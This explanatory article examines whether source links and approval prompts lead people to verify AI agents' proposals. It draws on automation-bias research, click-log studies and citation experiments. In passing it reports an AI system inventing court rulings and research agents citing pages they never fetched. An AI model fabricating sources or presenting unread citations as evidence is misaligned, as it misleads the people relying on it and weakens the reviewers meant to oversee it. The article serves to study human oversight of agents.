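# Do source links and approval prompts make people check an AI agent's work?

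## Source links, approval prompts and what counts as checking

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task in several steps, choosing which files to read and which tools to run. A basic chatbot returns one answer to one request, but an agent can also change things, for example by editing or deleting files, updating a database or paying a bill. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists unauthorised financial transactions among the possible consequences and points out that some wrong actions are irreversible.

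Agents commonly come with two safeguards against such mistakes. A source link is a citation in an agent's answer that a reader can open to see the page or document behind a claim. An approval prompt is a request for a person to allow or deny an action before the agent takes it.

Source links are useful because language models sometimes write false statements as fluently as true ones. A link reduces the time and effort needed to check a claim, because the reader can click instead of searching. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, recall the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a judge sanctioned lawyers for filing court rulings that an AI system had invented. Anyone who tried to open the rulings would have found nothing. Many chatbot answers refer to evidence without supplying any. In 368,644 real exchanges, Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% of answers contained wording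 that invoked research, reports or experts, but only 1.33% had an explicit web address in the saved text.

Approval prompts let a person judge an agent's steps as they happen. Agents are appealing because nobody has to spell out their steps, but this also means developers cannot test every sequence of actions in advance. Mitchell and colleagues note that the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight. In its 2026 framework for agents, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) asks organisations to define checkpoints that need human approval, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also asks them to audit the human overseers regularly, because it expects people to rely too heavily on capable agents.

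### A payment that looks right

Suppose an AI agent in a company's finance department reads a supplier's invoice and proposes to pay $48,200. It links to the invoice, which shows that amount, and an approval prompt asks a reviewer to allow or deny the payment. But the company's contract with the supplier, which the agent has not linked, grants a 5% discount worth $2,410, so the correct payment is $45,790.

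The reviewer opens the link, finds $48,200 at the bottom of the page, and approves the payment. The company overpays by $2,410 even though both safeguards worked as designed. The link is genuine, the document supports the figure, and a person looked at it before any money moved.

Biswas and Lin observe that a link lets people inspect a source but does not establish that the source supports the claim. Here the source does support the claim that the company was billed $48,200, but the reviewer needed to know what the company owes, which depends on two documents.

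### Trust, reliance, checking and verification

Four things could be happening when the reviewer approves, and research papers and product dashboards tend to confuse them. Trust is the reviewer's belief that the output is right. Reliance is acting on the output, whether or not the reviewer has checked it, and overreliance is acting on output that is wrong. Checking activity is anything that would look like scrutiny to an observer, such as opening a link or asking the agent whether it is sure. Verification is examining evidence that could show that a claim or action is wrong, and acting on that evidence.

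| | In the payment example | What usually measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | The reviewer believes $48,200 is right | A rating on a scale |
| Reliance | The reviewer approves the payment | A log of approvals |
| Checking activity | The reviewer opens the invoice | A log of opened links |
| Verification | The reviewer compares the invoice with the contract and stops the payment | A known error that the reviewer catches or misses |

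Checking always means checking something in particular. The reviewer who opened the invoice verified that the agent had copied the figure correctly, and would have caught a misread digit, but did not verify the payment itself.

People can rely more on a source they trust less. In interviews and think-aloud sessions for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said human experts knew more than AI systems but relied more on the AI, largely because social barriers put them off approaching the expert. This is a qualitative finding about students, but offices have similar barriers, since asking a colleague in procurement about a contract can also be awkward. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) examines the American Bar Association's Opinion 512, on lawyers' use of generative AI, and finds that its standard concerns verification and reliance rather than trust, since the law regulates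 conduct and not attitudes.

Knowing that a person relied on an AI's advice reveals little about how they reached their decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that a person who accepts AI advice may already have held the same view, right or wrong. So a log full of approvals for correct payments could come from a reviewer who checked carefully, one who didn't check at all, or one who would have paid the same sums without the AI's advice.

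*Verification Without Distrust* (2026) argues that checking can be a routine that implies no suspicion, as when an accountant reconciles the accounts with the bank's records each month. The paper disputes the assumption that people verify less as they trust more, which it traces through the research on oversight.

Checking activity is easily confused with verification because it is much easier to count. Biswas and Lin sorted users' next messages into accepting the answer, checking it ("What is your source?") and challenging it. Users visibly checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of the exchanges that contained something checkable. Biswas and Lin rightly decline to call this a rate of successful verification. A user who asks "Are you sure?" gets a reply from the same system that made the claim, and a user who looked the answer up elsewhere without saying so may be counted as accepting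 it. Research on AI advice has a similar gap. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of that research, found that nearly every study measures reliance in some form, but many do not measure verification.

### Automation bias

Psychologists studied this problem in aircraft cockpits long before people supervised language models. According to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described it in 1996 as automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of seeking and weighing other information. This bias leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows the aid's wrong advice without checking it against other available information, or despite that information.

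The supplier payment contains both. The reviewer misses the discount because the agent did not mention it, and then carries out the wrong proposal.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes the experiment that did most to quantify the idea. Eighty students flew a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to press. The experimenters told this half that the gauges and map were always accurate but the aid was not. Across 100 events, the aid stayed silent on six that needed a response and gave six directives that the gauges or map contradicted.

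Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Instruments on the same screen contradicted the aid's six wrong directives, but students followed an average of 3.92 of them (about 65%), and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

The omission figure is stronger evidence of the aid's effect because it compares groups with and without the aid on the same events. The commission figure has no control group, since people without an aid cannot follow its false directives. It shows how often people follow bad advice in this setting, but not how much worse the aid made them perform. The participants were also undergraduates earning course credit.

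Aviation Today (2000) reported that virtually all the trained pilots in a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco shut down an engine after a false fire message, although they were reminded of five other indicators of fire while preparing for the flight. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

In Skitka's experiment, students who had the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for students without it. A manager who looked only at total accuracy would keep the aid, probably rightly, but would not notice that it had introduced a new kind of error. Students followed the aid when it was wrong even though they underestimated its accuracy. They guessed that about 82% of its directives were right, when the true figure was 94%.

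Skitka tested whether telling people to check reduces errors in a second experiment with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Half the crews saw the word "Verify" with every directive. Neither this reminder, a second crew member, nor training that told participants they *must* verify made a difference to omission or commission errors. Training that explained the two kinds of error lowered commission errors from 3.84 out of six under the ordinary instructions to 2.59, but did not change omission errors. An approval prompt, unlike a word on a screen, halts the action until somebody answers. But if the answer is one click, it is not obvious that the halt would make anyone look at the gauges.

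### Why reliable automation lowers monitoring

Researchers call it complacency when a person assumes an automated system is working properly and monitors it too little. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Most people who approve payments are in this position, because the approval queue interrupts their other work. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, cite a later review that found the wider problem of automation bias in single tasks too, such as reading scans for cancer.

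Part of the explanation is that checks rarely find an error. Suppose the accounts agent gets 99 payments in 100 right and a full check takes five minutes. The reviewer then spends more than eight hours checking, on average, for every error found. Most checks find nothing and skipping one usually does no harm, so the reviewer learns that checking is a waste of time. Manzey and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which good experience raises trust, trust reduces the effort people put into cross-checking, and the lack of bad consequences reinforces the habit. The loop gets stronger as agents become more reliable. Fintech News Singapore reports that IMDA identifies the same risk, that users over-trust systems that have performed reliably in the past.

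Manzey and colleagues tested the loop, and their results support only some of it. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, with an aid that diagnosed faults. In the second of two experiments, 88 students saw either five or twenty correct diagnoses before a wrong one. The longer run did not make them significantly more likely to accept the wrong diagnosis. Of the students who had never seen the aid fail, nine (20%) accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with two (4.5%) of those who had seen it fail once at the start. These numbers are small, so the size of the gap is uncertain. After the early failure, trust ratings gradually rose again as the aid kept being right, but cross-checking stayed high, so trust ratings alone would not have shown the difference in behaviour.

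### Looking without seeing

The first experiment by Manzey and colleagues poses the biggest problem for measuring verification by logging clicks. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. The students had trained for hours and were warned in the instructions to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. To check, they had to click on individual readings, so the software recorded what each person opened.

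Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 accepted its wrong diagnosis. In a group of 14 who worked without one, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. Of the 18 who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was mistaken.

In the first experiment, students who caught the error slowed down over the contradictory readings, while those who missed it looked at them at their usual pace. In the second, the researchers stopped the simulation straight after the decision and asked students what they had seen. Eleven students had accepted the wrong diagnosis, five of them after opening everything relevant. Four of those five could not correctly report the readings, and three remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been far too low. Only one knew that the evidence contradicted the aid and followed the aid anyway. These numbers are small, but they agree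 with the timing data from the first experiment, and together the results give reason to doubt that people who open a source have checked it.

Jovchevski and colleagues would classify most of these cases differently from the last one. They define weak automation bias as following an aid without consulting accessible evidence against it, and strong automation bias as following it while aware of that evidence. The students who looked at the evidence but didn't notice it don't fit neatly into either category. Both definitions require the contrary evidence to be accessible. Approving the supplier payment without checking the contract therefore fits the weak form if the reviewer could have opened the contract in the company's files. If the reviewer had no access to it, Jovchevski and colleagues would not call the mistake automation bias, and the fault lies with whoever designed the review.

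The payment is in one respect harder to check than the capsule. The students would have found the contradiction if they had read their screens more carefully, but a reviewer could study the linked invoice closely and find nothing wrong.

### The question

Do people catch more of an agent's errors when they have a source link or approval prompt, or do they only feel surer? Low open rates and high approval rates can't answer this, because neither measures how many items were wrong. A reviewer who has opened the invoice and seen $48,200 has better grounds for confidence than one who saw no link, but still makes the same overpayment.

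To find out whether source links and approval prompts make people check an agent's work, we have to measure the errors people catch separately from their confidence. We also have to count the good proposals they reject, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. People do reject good advice. Jovchevski and colleagues describe research on "algorithm aversion", in which people who have seen an algorithm err then reject its advice even where it outperforms them.

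How useful an approval prompt looks depends on what it is compared with. It looks better than an agent that pays without asking if the reviewer ever stops one wrong payment. But many companies would not let an agent pay without asking, so their alternative to a prompt is a clerk who prepares the payment by hand with the contract open. That clerk resembles Skitka's students without an aid, who had only the instruments to go on and missed 3% of the events, while students with an aid missed 41% of the same events.

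## Find out how often people open the sources

A team that runs an AI agent usually has a log of the source links people opened, which gives it some evidence about checking before it plans any experiment. The log is usually summarized as an open rate, the share of answers or visits in which somebody opens a link. This rate is simple to compute but easy to misread, because it depends heavily on the denominator and on what the team counts as opening a link.

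### One log, four open rates

Suppose ten reviewers in the finance department each handle 100 payments a month, and the agent attaches three links to every payment. Two reviewers open the invoice link every time, three open one link all month, and five open none. Everyone visits each payment's page twice, once when it arrives and once to decide. The month's log then contains 203 link openings.

| Divided by | Calculation | Open rate |
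|---|---|---|
| Links shown | 203 of 3,000 | 7% |
| Page visits | 203 of 2,000 | 10% |
| Payments | 203 of 1,000 | 20% |
| Reviewers who opened anything | 5 of 10 | 50% |

All four figures are correct, so a vendor could truthfully report any of them. The rate per payment is the most useful for an audit, because each payment is a separate chance to lose money. But that 20% doesn't show that eight of the ten reviewers open almost none of the sources, so an auditor should also ask for each reviewer's rate.

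Raw counts are a worse measure of how often people open sources. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026) tested a tool that explains security warnings about software code. Participants opened the explanations of individual steps 134 times, and 12 of 16 people did so at least once. Neither number shows what share of the explanations people left closed, and the paper warns that its counts are not evidence of better outcomes.

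### Hovers, clicks and reading time

The choice of event matters as much as the denominator. He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, asked 372 people to write a short argumentative essay with the help of an AI research assistant. Each person got one of four layouts for the assistant's sources and saw about 26 citations. The software logged when people moved the cursor over a source card, when they clicked through to read the source, and for how long. These are the averages per person:

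| Layout of the sources | Hovers over source cards | Reading sessions | Total reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| List that stays closed until clicked | 5.5 | 4.5 | 69 seconds |
| Card that pops up over a citation | 6.2 | 1.2 | 23 seconds |
| List at the foot of the answer | 26.0 | 2.2 | 41 seconds |
| Sidebar next to the text | 33.1 | 2.6 | 52 seconds |

The sidebar got the most hovers and the closed list got the most reading, so a team's choice between them would depend on which it measured. Part of the difference is probably mechanical, because a cursor can pass over a card that is always on screen, while people have to click on a closed list before they see anything. Reading time also varied widely between people. With the closed list, it had a mean of 69 seconds and a standard deviation of 136, so a few heavy readers account for much of it. Everyone had to cite at least four sources to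 finish the task, which probably raised all of these numbers.

Reading time can overstate how much people check, because a page left open during a phone call also adds seconds. For an agent that proposes payments, it makes sense to log when the reviewer saw the relevant passage, in a preview or on the page itself, and whether that was before the decision, since a reviewer who opens the invoice after approving the payment may be filing it rather than checking it.

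### The Pew study of Google searches

The best-known open rate comes from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (July 2025), with a fuller account in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026). It is for AI Overviews, the summaries with source links that Google puts on many of its result pages. Throughout March 2025, 900 US adults let Pew track their browsing. They made 68,879 different Google searches, of which 12,593 (18%) produced an AI summary.

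When a page had a summary, people clicked a source cited in it in 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

The 1% is a share of visits to result pages with a summary. There were 91,121 visits to result pages overall, more than the number of searches because people return to the same page. If summaries appeared in the same share of visits as of searches, about 16,700 visits had one, and 1% of those is fewer than 200 clicks. Most summaries cited at least three sources, so the rate per displayed link is closer to a third of 1%.

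Pew inferred the clicks by running the same searches again in April. It counted a click on a cited source if the next address the person had visited matched one of the first three links in the new summary. This method misses clicks on a fourth source and on sources that Google had replaced by April. It may also overcount, because Pew credited a click to the summary when the link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results. Google called the methodology flawed and the set of searches unrepresentative, according to The Deep Dive (2025). Even if Pew missed two-thirds of the clicks on cited sources, the true rate would be only 3%.

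The comparison between 8% and 15% has a different weakness, because Google shows summaries more often for long queries and questions, and people may click less after such queries anyway. Chapekis and colleagues therefore fitted a logistic regression, a model of the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, to all 91,121 visits. It controlled for the query's length, whether it began with a question word, whether it had both a noun and a verb, and each person's own tendency to click. When a summary appeared, the odds of clicking an ordinary result were about half as high (the log-odds coefficient was −0.68, and e^−0.68 ≈ 0.51), and the odds of ending the session were about 60% higher. Both figures are for a baseline kind of query, because the model allows the summary's effect to vary with the query's wording.

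These controls apply to clicks on ordinary results, not to the 1%. They also cannot remove every difference between the two kinds of search, and Chapekis and colleagues make no causal claim. In the same model, a person one standard deviation above average in their tendency to click had about five times the average person's odds of clicking, a bigger difference than the one between pages with and without a summary. A company that wants more checking may therefore learn more from comparing its reviewers than from comparing its page designs.

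The 1% figure is weak evidence about high-stakes work. It covers whatever 900 people googled in a month, and someone looking up a film's running time has no reason to open a source. It does show that putting links next to an answer is far from enough to make people open them by default.

### An experiment with very different click rates

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, provided causal evidence, which Pew could not, that AI summaries reduce clicks to outside websites. They recruited 1,065 people to install a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI summaries from Google's pages, and almost nobody noticed. Where Google would have shown a summary, people made 0.38 outside clicks per search with the summary and 0.61 without it. The share of searches without any outside click was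 72% with the summary and 54% without it.

The summaries cut clicks by 38%, close to the 47% gap in Pew's figures, but the absolute rates are much further apart. In the experiment, 28% of searches with a summary led to at least one outside click, while Pew's figures add up to about 9% of visits. Agarwal and Sen logged clicks as they happened, among active Chrome users on desktop computers, and counted per search. Pew inferred clicks from the next address visited, in a panel built to represent the country, and counted per visit. The studies are also almost a year apart, and we can't tell how much each difference contributes. If a company compares its own open rate with a published one, the gap may mostly reflect how the clicks were counted, so it is safer to compare two groups in its own log.

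Most of these clicks went to ordinary results. In a later summary of the experiment, Agarwal and Sen report that links inside the AI summaries received about 8% of all clicks. Although people with and without summaries differed greatly in their clicking, they rated their satisfaction with Google the same, so satisfaction scores can't replace an open rate.

### Chatbots and research tools

Chatbots don't show a list of ordinary search results beside the answer, so the cited sources are the obvious place to check. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) watched 12 undergraduates use nine systems, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. The students asked questions such as why leaves change colour in autumn, then studied each answer and judged its accuracy without being told to look at the references.

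Hover and click rates stayed below 25% on every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovers and 12% for clicks. Average satisfaction was still mostly above 4 out of 5, and students often agreed with an answer without looking at its references.

The low rates are more striking than Pew's because judging accuracy was the whole task. But the paper's main text does not define what the percentages are shares of. ChatGPT gave 9.5 references per answer on average, so if students clicked 12% of references, they opened about one per answer, which might be enough for a simple question. If they instead clicked a reference in 12% of answers, they opened no sources for the other 88%. The figures are also rough because there were only 12 students, and a student who already knows why leaves turn red can judge that answer without a source. Students could also be highly satisfied without being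 careless if most of the answers were right.

In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 250,000 queries sent to two Allen Institute for AI tools between February and August 2025. One tool finds papers, and people followed a link from at least 15% of its result lists. The other writes literature reports with citations, and people followed a link to a paper from only about 4% to 6% of them.

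The second figure understates checking because readers can compare a claim with its source without opening the paper's own page. Clicking a citation in the report tool opens a card with an excerpt from the paper. Haddad and colleagues logged those clicks separately and found that they rose by 27% between a user's first and fourth queries. This relative increase would be small in absolute terms if few people opened the cards to begin with, but it suggests some readers learn to use the evidence as they get to know the tool.

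Haddad and colleagues treat link clicks as a sign that a report satisfied its reader, and their data give some support for this. Reports that a language model graded as high quality got clicks 5.5% of the time, compared with 3.8% for those it graded as low quality. If people clicked mainly out of doubt, the weaker reports would probably get more clicks. Many of these users were probably looking for papers to read, so an auditor who counts every click as a check would probably overestimate how often people check the work.

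### What professionals say they do

Workplace logs are scarcer, so some of the evidence comes from surveys and interviews. Ali, Rodríguez Velázquez and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce*, studied a technology company with more than 300,000 employees that had added AI answers with source links to its human resources search. Of 25 employees who answered a survey, 13 said they never or rarely clicked the sources. That is too few people to estimate a company-wide rate, but ten interviews help explain why employees might not click. Employees compared the AI's answer with the old search system, or asked a colleague, a manager or the HR department. Some thought the answer was enough for what they needed. One said, "I will not sell my house because of an AI answer", and described talking to several people before any big decision. Another thought colleagues trusted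 the answers too readily because they came from an internal company tool.

An open rate for this tool would group employees who phone HR to check an answer with those who believe whatever the company's software displays, because neither group opens the sources.

Academic authors and peer reviewers are more like the finance reviewer, since checking is part of their job. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers about citations and got 94 valid responses. Among the 30 who answered as reviewers, 76.7% said they do not thoroughly check a paper's references, and 80% had never suspected a fake one. Among authors, 41.5% said they copy ready-made reference entries without checking them. Of those who used AI tools, 17.3% said they had cited AI-suggested papers without reading them.

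All of this is self-reported, and Xu and colleagues warn that people tend to exaggerate their diligence, noting that 86.7% of respondents claimed to verify even though many admitted habits that suggest otherwise. The reviewers' figure therefore probably understates the neglect, although with 30 people the margin of error runs from roughly 59% to 88%. "Thoroughly" is also a strict standard. A reviewer who looks up only the three references that a paper's argument depends on may answer no and still be doing the job sensibly.

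Xu and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't rely on anyone's memory. They ran citation-checking software over 56,381 published papers on AI and computer security, checked its 2,530 warnings by hand, and found 604 papers (1.07%) with at least one invalid citation. Reviewers had let all 604 through, although searching for the cited titles would have exposed many of the invalid citations. The study covers only published papers, so it can't show how many invalid citations reviewers caught. The manual checking took 16 people about a month, which partly explains why volunteer reviewers skip it.

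### When an unopened link means an unchecked claim

An open rate sets an upper limit on how often people compare the agent's work with the linked source. If reviewers open the invoice for 20% of payments, and nothing else in the agent's window displays it, they have compared at most 20% of payments with the linked invoice. They may have verified other payments in another way, but they may not have verified every payment whose invoice they opened, because people can open a document without taking in what it says. In Manzey's first experiment, most of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to check it.

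A low open rate in a finance department has several innocent explanations, and the log can help test them. Reviewers may already know the answer, as with a rent payment that is the same every month. In that case, they should open far more links for new suppliers than for familiar ones. They may reasonably judge the stakes too low to justify the effort, but then they should open the invoice for a $48,200 payment more often than the invoice for an $80 one. If they don't, low stakes cannot be the reason. Or they may check elsewhere, in which case the accounting system's access records should show them looking up the contract or purchase order shortly before they approve.

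The same approach works for high open rates. Clicks that come after the decision, or that cluster on the top link, look more like habit or curiosity than checking. A team can also pick a few dozen recent payments and ask the reviewer, on the same day, how they knew the amount was right. The answers will still be self-reports, but asking about a particular payment leaves less room for a flattering generalisation than asking "Do you usually check?"

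Reviewers can't assume that an agent has read the sources it cites. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) found that several research agents fetched the full page for fewer than a third of the links they cited, though they may have seen extracts in their search results.

Sometimes an unopened link does mean that nobody checked the agent's work. For example, an agent may prepare a large first payment to a new supplier when the only copy of the invoice is behind the agent's link. The reviewer cannot know the amount from memory or look it up in another system, so if the log shows an approval and no opened link, nobody has compared the figure with the invoice. An auditor with limited time should start with these payments, because their open rate comes closest to measuring whether anyone checked.

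## Work out what source links do to trust and reliance

People leave most source links closed, but seeing the links may still change how much they believe the answer. In two experiments published in 2025, links made people trust AI answers more, even when some links were broken or irrelevant. In a third experiment published that year, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI supplied links. These results are compatible, mainly because the first two experiments measured how people rated an answer and the third measured what they did with it.

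### Citations to random pages

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recruited 303 people online and let each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. GPT-4 wrote answers of up to three sentences, with zero, one or five citations depending on the participant's group. Each citation was a number in brackets that showed a web address when participants hovered over it. Some participants got addresses from a Google search for the answer's text, while others got addresses picked at random from the citations for other people's questions. After each answer, participants rated their trust in it from 1 to 10.

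Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be chance. In a regression that controlled for age, education, politics and other traits, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with valid ones, but still about 0.13 points higher than with no citations.

That last figure is uncertain. The two coefficients behind it each have a standard error of about 0.09, and the regression treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people. Ratings from the same person tend to be similar, so the true uncertainty is larger than those standard errors imply. Random citations may have added anywhere from nothing to nearly as much as valid ones.

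The gap between valid and random citations is also hard to explain, and much of it probably comes from chance differences between the people in each group. The two kinds of citation looked identical until somebody hovered over them, and people did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). If seeing an irrelevant address caused the whole gap of 0.27 points, it would have to lower the ratings of inspected answers by about 2.7 points (0.27 ÷ 0.098). Inspected answers with random citations averaged 7.55, so inspected answers with valid ones would have to average more than 10, the top of the scale. Ding and colleagues also checked whether people gave later answers lower ratings after finding a bad citation, as they might if they had lost faith in the chatbot, and found no drop.

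The rise in trust when answers have any citations at all is more believable, partly because a much larger experiment also found it.

### Trust as anti-monitoring

Ding and colleagues interpret their results using the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that to trust someone is to stop monitoring them. For example, a customer who trusts a mechanic doesn't stand over the repair. On this view of "trust as anti-monitoring", a citation can raise trust because it gives people the chance to check, whether or not they take it, and a person who does check is showing some distrust.

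People gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they checked, which fits the second prediction. But this is a correlation, so the cause is unclear. Doubts about an answer may lead people to check its citations, what they find may lower their rating, or a difficult question may make them both check the citations and rate the answer lower.

A "check" in this experiment was also only a mouse hover, which showed a page's address but none of its contents. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 hovered over at least one. These were 59 of the 101 people with five citations per answer and 24 of the 96 with one. Five citations may make people more curious, but the cursor is also more likely to pass over one by accident when there are five.

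Anti-monitoring, which treats checking as a sign of distrust, describes a customer's trust in a mechanic reasonably well, but it would be a bad rule for a finance department, where checking is routine. A company that followed this rule might see reviewers opening source links less often and welcome it as proof that they had come to trust the agent, when they may have stopped doing their job.

### The same answers with and without links

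In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults the same text and varied only its presentation. The text came from Google's AI answers to nine queries, such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. One randomly chosen group saw the plain answers, another saw them with clickable links, and four more saw other variations. People rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on seven-point scales. Li and Aral measured trust as the average of the five ratings, with bias reversed.

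Links raised trust by 0.091 points, only about 1.5% of the scale's range, and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.121 points. For comparison, another group saw a line stating what percentage of users had found AI answers on the topic helpful. The percentage was random, but trust was 0.213 points lower when it was between 5 and 35 than when it was between 65 and 95.

To find out whether bad links also raise trust, Li and Aral replaced one link in seven of the nine answers. In five answers the new link was broken, and in two it worked but led to an irrelevant page. Each participant saw the bad link in some answers and the original in others. Trust was 0.021 points lower with the bad link, a difference that could be due to chance, and even a pessimistic estimate puts the fall at only about 0.05. Li and Aral conclude that links raise trust whether or not they are valid. Their evidence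 supports this for answers with one bad link, but they didn't test answers in which every link was invented.

They left the other two answers unchanged because Google had already got them wrong. The answer about fighting inflation recommended more government spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Yet inflation was one of only three topics on which links clearly raised trust, along with civilian oversight of the police and jobs replaced by AI. One topic out of nine is weak evidence, but people seem to have found this wrong answer more believable because it came with links, even though the title of a cited article showed the mistake.

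The effect of links was larger for people without a college degree and for people who had never worked in technology. It was also larger for Democrats than for Republicans, but that difference may have more to do with the queries than with the links, because five of the queries were about policy disputes. How often people used AI made no significant difference to the effect, so a company shouldn't assume that frequent users are unaffected.

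### Highlighting doubtful passages

Uncertainty highlighting colours parts of an answer according to how confident the system is in them. In Li and Aral's version, green meant that Google had found similar content on the web, and orange meant that it had found different content or nothing relevant. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.157 points and willingness to share by 0.179 points, and it changed both ratings more than links did.

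Li and Aral report that highlighting lowers trust whether the confidence it shows is high or low. Their figures suggest that the drop came almost entirely from answers with only orange highlighting. Each participant saw some answers with both green and orange and some with orange only, but none with green only. Trust was 0.338 points lower with orange only than with both colours. If people saw the two versions about equally often, the average effect of −0.157 implies an effect of roughly −0.33 for orange only and almost zero for both colours together.

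Lower trust in an orange passage may be appropriate, because the researchers used orange for claims they knew had conflicting evidence online. But people didn't respond to the warning by looking harder. They spent about five seconds less on each answer than people who saw the same answers without highlighting. The highlighted answers had no links, though, so suspicious readers had nothing to open. A product that put a source link next to each orange passage might get a different result.

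Experiments that measured decisions are somewhat more encouraging. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises several in which signs of uncertainty made people accept fewer wrong answers. But highlighting individual words often slowed people down and did not reliably help them both accept right answers and reject wrong ones. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which highlighting made people reject more correct answers too. A payment reviewer who sees orange highlighting on half the invoices might likewise reject good payments, or learn to ignore the colour.

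### Do trusting people click more?

Li and Aral also found that people who trusted the AI more clicked more and spent less time evaluating its answers. The data can't show that these people opened sources without reading them, because the software counted every click on the page, including those needed to answer six rating questions. Also, only about one in five of the people in this analysis had any source links to open.

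The differences were also tiny. The average page got about eight clicks and took nearly a minute, and each extra point of trust went with 0.11 more clicks and 1.1 fewer seconds. Trust accounted for about 0.1% of the variation in either measure.

The comparison between randomly chosen groups is more informative. People with links made 0.33 more clicks and spent 5.9 seconds longer per answer than people who saw the same answers without links. Most of the extra time came on the first three answers. The six-second average could mean that everyone glanced at the links, or that one person in ten spent a minute reading a source. Either way, links caused some inspection as well as some extra trust.

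### The experiment with right and wrong answers

Neither experiment shows whether links lead people into mistakes, because neither was designed to compare right answers with wrong ones. Extra trust does no harm when the answer is right. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, and their results are the strongest evidence that links can help.

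Kim and colleagues gave 308 US adults eight difficult questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, people saw an answer from an AI system called Theta, gave their own answer and rated their confidence in it. The researchers had written Theta's answers in advance with commercial AI tools. Half of Theta's answers were right, half came with an explanation, and half came with three source links. Each participant saw all eight combinations of these features once, randomly assigned to the questions. People could open the links but were told not to search elsewhere, and nobody told them how often Theta was right.

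The last column of this table is the average accuracy over the right and wrong answers:

| What came with Theta's answer | People agreed when Theta was right | People agreed when Theta was wrong | People's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Source links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Explanation and source links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

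Without explanations, links cut agreement with wrong answers by ten percentage points. With 308 answers in each group, the true effect is probably between 3 and 17 points. Links also raised agreement with right answers by six points, though that rise could be chance. There is good statistical evidence that links affected agreement with right and wrong answers differently (p = 0.002). Explanations, by contrast, raised agreement with both.

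People with links still accepted more than two-thirds of Theta's wrong answers, and their overall accuracy was close to what they would have got by tossing a coin. This is partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answer usually looked more plausible than the right one. A reviewer who knows the company's suppliers should do better.

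The table also shows why the best design depends on how often the AI is right. People accepted the fewest errors with links alone, but they accepted more right answers when the links came with an explanation. If these percentages stayed the same at other levels of AI accuracy, links with an explanation would produce more correct decisions overall once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time, as a useful agent should be. But this calculation gives rejecting a good payment the same weight as approving a bad one. Rejecting a good payment usually delays it by a day, while approving a bad one may lose the money for good, so a finance team may still prefer links alone.

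### Who opened the sources

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one for each of the four answers with links. Participants opened a source for 26% of the answers with links.

When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but opened none. When its wrong answers had no links, the average was 19.5%. People who opened a source also spent about twice as long on the question, 2.1 minutes compared with 1.1. But people chose for themselves whether to open one, and those who did may have been more careful anyway.

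The same figures mean that when the AI's answer was wrong, people who opened a source still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. They may have opened the wrong link of the three, or missed the relevant line. A log would have recorded all of these visits as checks.

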